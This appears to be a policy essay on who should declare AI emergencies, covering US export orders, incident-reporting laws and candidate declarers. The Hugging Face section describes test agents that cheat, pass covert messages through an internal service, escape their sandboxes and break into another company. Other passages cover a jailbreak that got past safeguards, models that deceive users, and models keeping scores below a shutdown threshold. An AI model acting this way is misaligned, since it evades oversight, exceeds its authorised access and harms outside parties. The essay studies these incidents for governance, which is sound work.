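In September 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI shelved the release of its new flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its makers and users intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

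OpenAI did this without an outside order, whereas *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 earlier in the year to a US government directive. OpenAI gave up weeks of sales and publicity for its best product while its rivals kept releasing theirs. So a developer can act against its immediate commercial interest because of its own tests, even when those tests concern behaviour rather than a published capability threshold.

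The decision is weaker evidence about thresholds like Anthropic's. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI would have borne much of the damage itself through lost customers and blame, so its share of L was unusually large. When a faster research programme puts the whole world at risk, the developer bears only a small part of the possible loss and keeps most of the gain. One well-publicised refusal also can't show how often developers refuse, because there is no list of models that failed an internal test and went on sale anyway.

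## Government powers and reporting deadlines for dangerous AI systems

On 12 June 2026 the US government limited the release of a leading AI model for the first time. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

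### The day before the shutdown

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying system, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations that used it to protect their own systems by finding software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests.

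Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

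| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, early | Officials urge Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, by the government's account |
| 12 June, 13:00 | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by the company's account |
| 12 June, 17:21 | The Commerce Department's order arrives |
| 12 June, about 22:00 | Anthropic cuts off access |
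| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |

The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute that evening. Willison (2026) recorded the first failure at 21:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The shutdown came roughly a day after Jassy's warning.

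Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which made him the declarer. But Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had also spent much of that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. The assessor's identity is less clear. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was asked about this at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own assessment and that this job belonged to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

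### Two accounts of the danger

Officials described the order as a last resort. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to deal with the problem and the government had acted reluctantly. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". The same article reports that officials had told Anthropic the release would be the first test of an executive order on AI that Trump signed on 2 June. The officials believed the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's full hacking ability.

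The government had also begun to distrust Anthropic before the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic got approval for 111 organisations to use Mythos and later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

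Anthropic's side disputes most of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained a demand to take the model down but no details of the threat. Another told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned release and that nobody had objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow. It essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which is routine work for people who defend computer systems.

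Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do. Several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic named could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, taking Fable offline prevented very little harm, so L in the cost test was close to zero.

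These tests cover only what was in Amazon's report. A more skilled attacker might have got further with the same trick, and an official with only a day to decide could reasonably worry about that. Anthropic also had a stake in the result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to Dawn.

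The government has published no technical evidence. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own assessor disagreed with the supposed justification for the order, which was that the safeguards were weak. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but much of it comes from Anthropic, and classified evidence could change that conclusion.

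Some people saw the order as retaliation. In early 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. Public evidence doesn't settle whether the order was retaliation, and issuing an order without publishing the reasons makes such suspicion likely.

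### An export rule used as an emergency power

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department sends these letters fairly often to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. They are quick because they skip the review of licence applications, in which the State, Defense and Energy departments take part. Kessler confirmed that no such review took place in June and said none was necessary. One official could therefore act within hours, as a nuclear shift manager can, but without a table of criteria agreed beforehand.

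The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department cited a risk of that kind as the reason for the order but gave no details. A breach could bring criminal and civil penalties.

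Lawyers doubt that either ground covers what the department did. Fable 5 stays on a server, and users exchange text with it over the internet. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had not treated remote access to software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it didn't have that power yet. Mayer Brown also calls it unprecedented to use a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to restrict every foreign person. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because US law treats giving them controlled technology as an export.

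Legion LegalTech, a US company with staff in Canada that used Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on whether the order was legal. An emergency order that lasts three weeks or less will usually end before a court can rule on it. The government can therefore issue a similar order again, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal".

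### How access returned

Talks began that weekend. The first concession was a second letter from Lutnick, dated 26 June, which let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

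Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

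Nobody outside the talks knows which of these changes mattered. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was unclear what Anthropic had done about access by foreign nationals, the subject of the order. Foreigners could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, as they could before 12 June.

### What the June order lacked

The order improved on the developers' own procedures because it was fast and came from an official with no financial stake in the model. But it left out most of what a rule for declaring emergencies has to specify.

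#### Published criteria

Six days after the shutdown, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) asks what standards and evidence the department had used, whether other models had the same ability, and how a developer could tell if its own model might be next. An official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, but a developer can't apply that criterion without knowing how the government measures that level.

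The existence of a jailbreak is not a workable criterion either. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and many security specialists agree. If any jailbreak justified an order, an official could shut down any model at their own discretion from the day of its release.

The executive order of 2 June was meant to make the process clearer by asking agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. The administration had still not published the resulting framework by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which calls the new system a de facto licensing regime. Developers had already begun to comply with informal requests. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it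 to. Such requests have no criteria or end date, and nobody can challenge them in court.

#### A graded response

The department went from no restriction to a worldwide ban in one step. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5, but the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users were vetted organisations that were meant to have access to its hacking capabilities. Banks and software companies that were using Mythos to repair their systems lost access that night. Two weeks later the department restored access for some of them while keeping Fable 5 unavailable, which suggests that it could have treated the models differently from the start. It might also have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique and imposed a ban only if the company failed.

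Grading the response requires a way to grade the danger. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond what other tools already offer?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

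According to Anthropic, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first question because cheaper models could do the same work. A jailbreak that anyone could copy from a website and use to attack many kinds of systems would score high on all four questions. The scale would give officials and companies a common language, but companies that sell these models are writing it. It also does not yet tie any score to a government action.

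#### A rule for standing down

The restriction applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order had no expiry date or required review date. The House members asked what criteria the department would use to withdraw the requirement, how long this would take, and who in the administration would decide. Anthropic had to negotiate without knowing the answers. The order lasted 18 days, which is short for an emergency power, but Anthropic's size and customer base probably helped. A small developer would have had less to offer in negotiations and might have run out of money before the order was lifted.

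Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that these gaps matter even if the government was right about the danger, because a sound warning should be handled through a better process than weighing one company's word against another's. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic had similarly accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

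### Deadlines for reporting incidents

No law required Amazon to call the White House. Laws on reporting AI incidents put the duty on the developer and mostly apply after harm has occurred. Two US states and the European Union have such laws for developers of the most advanced models, often called frontier models.

California's SB 53, whose reporting section Counsel Stack reproduces, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which outside experts drafted for the European Commission,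 sets deadlines in days for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law.

| Rule | Starting event | Limit | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer discovers the risk | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
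| RAISE Act | Developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| RAISE Act, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer discovers the risk | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
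| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days | Same |
| EU code, death | Same | 10 days | Same |
| EU code, other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Same | 15 days | Same |

The event that starts a deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. Suppose a developer's logs contain clear evidence of an incident on 1 March, staff read them that day, and executives debate until 10 March whether it counts. In New York the report is due on 4 March, because the developer had the facts on 1 March. In California the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 10 March, which would make the report due on 25 March. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) prevents this delay through its wording. It works much like the rule for nuclear plants, except that in New York the time starts only when somebody at the company learns the facts.

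The EU code's reporting deadlines start when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Developers have ten days to report a death but only two to report a disrupted power grid, probably because a grid failure may still be spreading and an early report can limit the damage, while the link between a model and one person's death can take longer to establish.

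California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. This counts without any injury if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody does not count, so if Amazon had kept quiet in June, Anthropic would probably not have had to tell California anything.

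All of these rules are meant to reduce the stigma of reporting. California and New York exempt the reports from their public-records laws. In the EU, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. California and New York also let members of the public file reports, so an incident can still be reported if the developer stays silent. California's first public figures will come in an annual summary due from January 2027, with company names removed, so it is too early to tell whether developers report on time.

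### What happens after a report

A law can require developers to report incidents without giving the officials who receive the reports the power to declare an emergency. A nuclear plant reports to officials who can order an evacuation. In California, an AI developer reports incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review each report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The law's section on reporting does not authorize the office to order the developer to do anything. New York's office has much the same role.

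Reports still inform decisions that others make. New York will require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, so officials may learn of a danger before the public can use the model. In the EU, developers that sign the code must submit a safety report on each model before release and update it as the risks change, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

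Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model, including through direct access. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. The law calls this a request, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

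Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of outside experts can also send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can open an evaluation in response. Like the World Health Organization's emergency committees, the panel can assess a risk but has no power to declare an emergency.

| | US order of June 2026 | EU powers since August 2026 |
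|---|---|---|
| Declarer | Commerce Secretary | European Commission |
| Criteria | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Action must be "necessary and appropriate"; orders to reduce a risk need serious, substantiated concern after an evaluation |
| Speed | About a day | No time limit; evaluation and talks with the developer may come first |
| Appeal | A customer sued, then dropped the case | EU courts |
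| Expiry | None | None fixed in the law |

The Commission's procedure is fairer to the developer and gives it more chance to correct a mistake. But it is poorly suited to a danger that grows within hours, because the Commission would normally gather evidence and talk to the developer before restricting anything. Neither system has a quick first step that lapses after a few days unless someone justifies extending it.

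### Bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to replace improvisation with a statute on frontier AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in when the government would step in.

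Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so official delay would keep the model off the market instead of leaving it on. But prior approval does little about dangers that appear after release. People close to Anthropic say the government knew about Fable 5 in advance and did not object, so a licensing office might well have approved it on 8 June and learned of the jailbreak on 11 June, when everyone else did.

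Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Without them, a regulator that can block a model would have to explain each decision from scratch, and developers would again find its decisions hard to predict. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see evidence when the developer's staff do, like the NRC's resident inspectors at a nuclear plant. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI abilities grow. Most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, which is a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

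A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, is closest to an ordinary emergency declaration. It would have the Secretary of Homeland Security decide after consulting others. Naming one official removes the doubt about authority that delayed the manager of Claymore. Consultation can bring in people who understand the model, but waiting for everyone to reply can delay the decision.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, with reported thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California uses nearly the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. These figures make it easier to agree on how bad an outcome must be, but they supply only L in the cost test. An official also needs to know how likely the outcome must be before acting. If the threshold applies only once 50 people have died, the declaration comes after the harm, as most famine declarations do. If any chance of 50 deaths is enough,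 nearly every powerful model qualifies. A workable rule has to specify a probability or test results that stand in for one, and relying on test results runs into the measurement problems that Anthropic and METR met in July.

### China's four severity levels

In February 2025, China issued a new national emergency plan that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as hazards that call for mass monitoring and prevention, according to Zhang and colleagues. In September 2025, TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI. The guide sorts incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, such as cyberattacks that use AI and tampering with a model.

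The guide advises companies that provide AI services on what to do before, during and after an emergency. It is not a law, so in practice the provider will make the first judgement about an incident's level. A provider that grades its own incident has the same reasons to choose a low level as anyone else whose business would suffer from declaring an emergency. For natural disasters, accidents and epidemics, by contrast, China's Emergency Response Law has governments issue the public warnings, on a four-colour scale from blue to red.

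China's general rules for cybersecurity incidents set much shorter deadlines. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a relatively serious incident, and most other network operators have had four. California allows up to 15 days for an AI incident that poses no imminent danger to life. But the Chinese rules were written for hacked or failing networks, and they probably would not cover a model that helped someone plan a biological attack.

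The Chinese government also regulates AI before any emergency. Since 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Zhang and colleagues point out that these requirements mainly concern content and ordinary security. They recommend that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks, with safeguards planned in advance for each threshold. These thresholds would be based on what a model can do before anything has gone wrong, unlike the four levels, which grade incidents.

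## Choosing who should declare AI alert levels

Lawmakers who want a way to switch off dangerous AI have said much less about who should use it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, write that it is still "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. They cite a poll in which half of US adults said AI development should pause. It was taken in September, after a summer of incidents with out-of-control AI systems.

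*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines a kill switch as a way to quickly shut down a process that people believe is contributing to harm. Refineries and chemical plants have them. OpenAI in effect had one in the summer of 2026, since it could stop its own tests at any time. On 27 June its on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop them, and two weeks later the AI agents in those tests broke into another company.

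### The intrusion into Hugging Face

That company was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's tests, called ExploitGym, measure how well a model can find and use security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

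The agents were trying to cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and agents stuck on those looked for answers elsewhere. They used Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages, to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and got in with login details its users had left exposed online.

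| 2026, Universal Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the tests and advise against stopping them |
| 5 July, 19:50 | After an outage, responders open a security incident and find that someone has taken administrator control of Artifactory |
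| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract secrets from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | Last day of the intrusion into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its own systems |
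| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Most of these times come from OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that Hugging Face had detected the attack earlier in the week of its announcement and had worked out, largely with its own AI, that an autonomous agent system was behind it. OpenAI then got in touch, but only as a worried customer. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates that contact to 16 July, while OpenAI's report dates it to 17 July. OpenAI learned of its own role three or four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and was told they had already been cancelled because the attacker had used them.

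Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told the victim that day and the public the next day. The long delay came before that, in the nearly eight days between the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server and the alert of 19 July. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from one server to administrator-level control across several groups of servers.

The staff who answered the 27 June alert worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, but still let the tests run, so poor detection does not explain why the tests continued. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have prompted a faster response, and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. OpenAI is now writing criteria for escalating such behaviour and clearer rules on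 who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

The law did little to fill the gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the hacks, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the European law did require a report but may not cover the next incident.

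### Six tests for a declarer

A good declarer of AI alert levels would meet six conditions:

- It sees the evidence as soon as the evidence exists, and nobody else chooses what to show it.
- It understands what the evidence means.
- It can decide before the harm spreads.
- It bears little of the cost of declaring.
- The people who must obey accept its right to decide.
- It answers for both kinds of error, missed declarations and false alarms.

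The last condition is the easiest to forget. A declarer who is held accountable only for false alarms will wait too long, while one held accountable only for misses will keep the alert level raised, as US officials did with the colour-coded terrorism scale. The ratings below are rough judgements, and no candidate does well on everything.

| Candidate | Sees the evidence | Understands it | Speed | Free of the cost | Accepted right to decide | Answers for both errors |
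|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety officer | Yes | Yes | Minutes | No | Inside the company | Mainly for false alarms |
| Embedded evaluators | Mostly | Yes | Days to weeks | Mostly | Little | Little |
| Regulator or minister | If the law provides for it | Varies | About a day | Partly | Yes | Yes, but slowly |
| Independent panel | What others send it | Yes | Days | Yes | Partly | Little |
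| Automatic trigger | A few measurements | No | Seconds | Yes | Depends on who set it | Only through its designers |
| International body | What states send it | Varies | Days to weeks | Partly | If states agree | To its member states |

#### The developer's safety officer

OpenAI's logs held evidence of the agents' behaviour for weeks before any outsider could have seen it. In most types of AI incident, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), almost nobody but the developer can see the hazard before it does harm. The developer's safety officer can also end a test at once, without asking a court or a minister.

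But developers also have the least incentive to report what they see, as Gomez and colleagues point out. A safety officer's salary, shares and friendships depend on the company that a declaration would embarrass. The usual reply is that a nuclear shift manager has the same conflict of interest and mostly declares on time, but that manager works from criteria a regulator has approved and with logs that inspectors can read afterwards. The comparison will hold for AI only when safety officers have approved criteria, logs open to inspectors, and legal protection against dismissal for declaring.

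The staff at OpenAI probably expected hacking in a test of hacking, and took the alert on 27 June for more of the same. Self-interest is a poor explanation, because pausing one test would have done OpenAI very little harm. If the staff's expectations were the reason, a completely independent declarer with no better criteria might have made the same choice.

#### Evaluators embedded in the company

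Evaluators who work inside a developer see much of what its staff see but own no shares that could bias their judgment. METR's team at Anthropic was able to say publicly that the company's August wording was too firm only because the team had read the private estimates of research speed.

However, these evaluators have access only at the company's invitation. If they could halt its research, the company would have a reason to admit fewer of them, and evaluators who want to be invited back already have an incentive to avoid conflict with it. A legal right of access, like the one the draft SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators, would answer most of this objection.

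Evaluators are better suited to assessing an emergency than declaring one, because their assessments can take weeks or months. METR's assessment at Anthropic ran from August to October. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study how its models had behaved. Their report appeared on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion. Similarly, the NRC's resident inspectors at nuclear plants watch and report but leave the declaration to the shift manager. An evaluator's written finding could still start a time limit for whoever makes the declaration.

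#### A national regulator or minister

Only a government can bind every developer in a country, and it answers to courts and voters. Rasser wants the United States to create an AI security review agency by statute, with new legal powers to order emergency remedies, proper funding and safeguards against control by the industry it oversees. Allied countries would eventually recognise each other's reviews. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

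Rasser expects critics to say that such an agency would serve either the industry or whichever politicians were in power. He answers that the United States already has this problem in a worse form, because private companies' claims can determine what the government does when no institution checks them. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June began with one such claim. He adds that the same process should apply to every developer.

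Other critics object to the switch itself, as in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). A compulsory switch could do harm if attackers seized it or an official turned off a model that hospitals were relying on. These risks are good reasons to limit an order to one model and make it expire within days. They are weaker reasons for giving nobody the power to issue one, since some official will improvise that power in a crisis.

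#### An independent expert panel

A panel of outside specialists can report unwelcome findings without losing sales or votes. The Famine Review Committee has done so against the wishes of governments, and an AI panel could do the same when governments or developers object. But a panel takes time to assemble and relies on others for information. The agents at Hugging Face would have finished long before a committee could meet, even if it met within 48 hours, as WHO's first did.

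Keeping a few panel members on permanent call could shorten the delay, though not to minutes. More importantly, some decisions can wait for days, such as whether AI is doubling the pace of research or whether it is safe to end a shutdown. A panel is especially useful for deciding when to end emergency measures, as one was on Guadeloupe.

#### An automatic trigger

An automatic trigger removes the risk that a person will lose their nerve or hesitate out of worry for their career. Sensors at a refinery halt the process when they detect dangerous conditions, and OpenAI hopes eventually to have fully autonomous shutdowns for severe cases of AI misbehaviour. It has already adopted part of this approach for the most severe alerts, when staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software to end a test if nobody answers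 the alert.

An automatic trigger can measure the wrong thing. If a high benchmark score would halt a profitable project, everyone involved has a reason to keep the score down, and a capable model might also learn to stay below the threshold. A refinery's pressure gauge avoids this problem because its reading doesn't depend on what the staff want. Automatic triggers also stop safe work by mistake.

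Engineers reduce both errors by combining detectors. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of real dangers and each raise a false alarm on 5% of safe runs. If a shutdown requires at least two to agree, and they fail independently, the system misses 2.8% of dangers and stops only 0.7% of safe runs. AI monitors that all read the same record of a model's reasoning probably won't fail independently, so the gain would be smaller. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but it improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this is not a fully independent test.

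An automatic trigger is therefore a good choice where stopping causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, as with a single test, but not for a model with millions of users.

#### An international body

Developers, servers and victims are often in different countries, and an international body could warn everyone at once. A national government may go easy on a company it regards as a national champion, and acting alone leaves its country exposed to whatever others build. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. Its title quotes this last objection, made about systems from the United States.

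An international body that declared AI alert levels would see the evidence last, and the states with the most advanced AI are the least likely to let it switch anything off. Supporters can answer that it needs much less power than that. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states agreed to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries at risk of any accident that might spread significant radiation across borders. The agency passes on warnings and offers help, but it doesn't declare the plant's emergency or shut the reactor. A body with the same role for AI would still need to know which incidents to pass on.

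### Which incidents need an international response

Gomez and colleagues designed a test for this in 2026, and then tried it on ten incidents. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. The incident is within scope. Some governments exclude military uses, for example.
3. A model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone stole a model's weights, or the developer lost control of it.
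4. The incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case the assessor judges them together.
5. The harm belongs to a recognised category and reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale.
6. Containing the incident requires countries to work together.
7. Permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. The incident was a near miss that exposed a weakness other developers or countries may share.

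The three possible outcomes are "escalate", which means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert", which means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard", which means that no international response is necessary. An incident that meets the third criterion escalates immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm. This follows WHO's rule that a state must report even one case of smallpox. Otherwise, an incident escalates if the harm is severe and spreading across borders.

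| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese state-linked spying with Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian-funded influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database with 1.5 million access tokens; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
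| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed role for AI; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

These results show where the criteria are hard to apply, but not how accurate they are. The researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and made the judgements, and they had no agreed list of right answers to check their judgements against. Two of the five escalations, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, are also doubtful. Both passed the severity test once the researchers pooled the individual cases, but neither reached level 4 in any category of the written scale. Each scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining scores.

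More usefully, Gomez and colleagues identify four design features of existing laws that cause them to miss incidents. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a shorter account by Gomez and Machado for general readers, covers three of them.

One mistake is to wait for confirmed harm. A developer can see that someone has stolen its model but usually can't see what the thief does with it, so a rule that requires an injury first will rarely lead to a report in time. Another mistake is to judge every event separately. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while all the images together rate 4 or 5.

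Some thresholds also fail because nobody can apply them under pressure. The EU's law covers breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, but a developer would first have to list all those duties and decide what counts as a breach of each. California's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, are clear but leave out a lot, such as a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. The EU's rules for financial firms are a better model, with measurable limits such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

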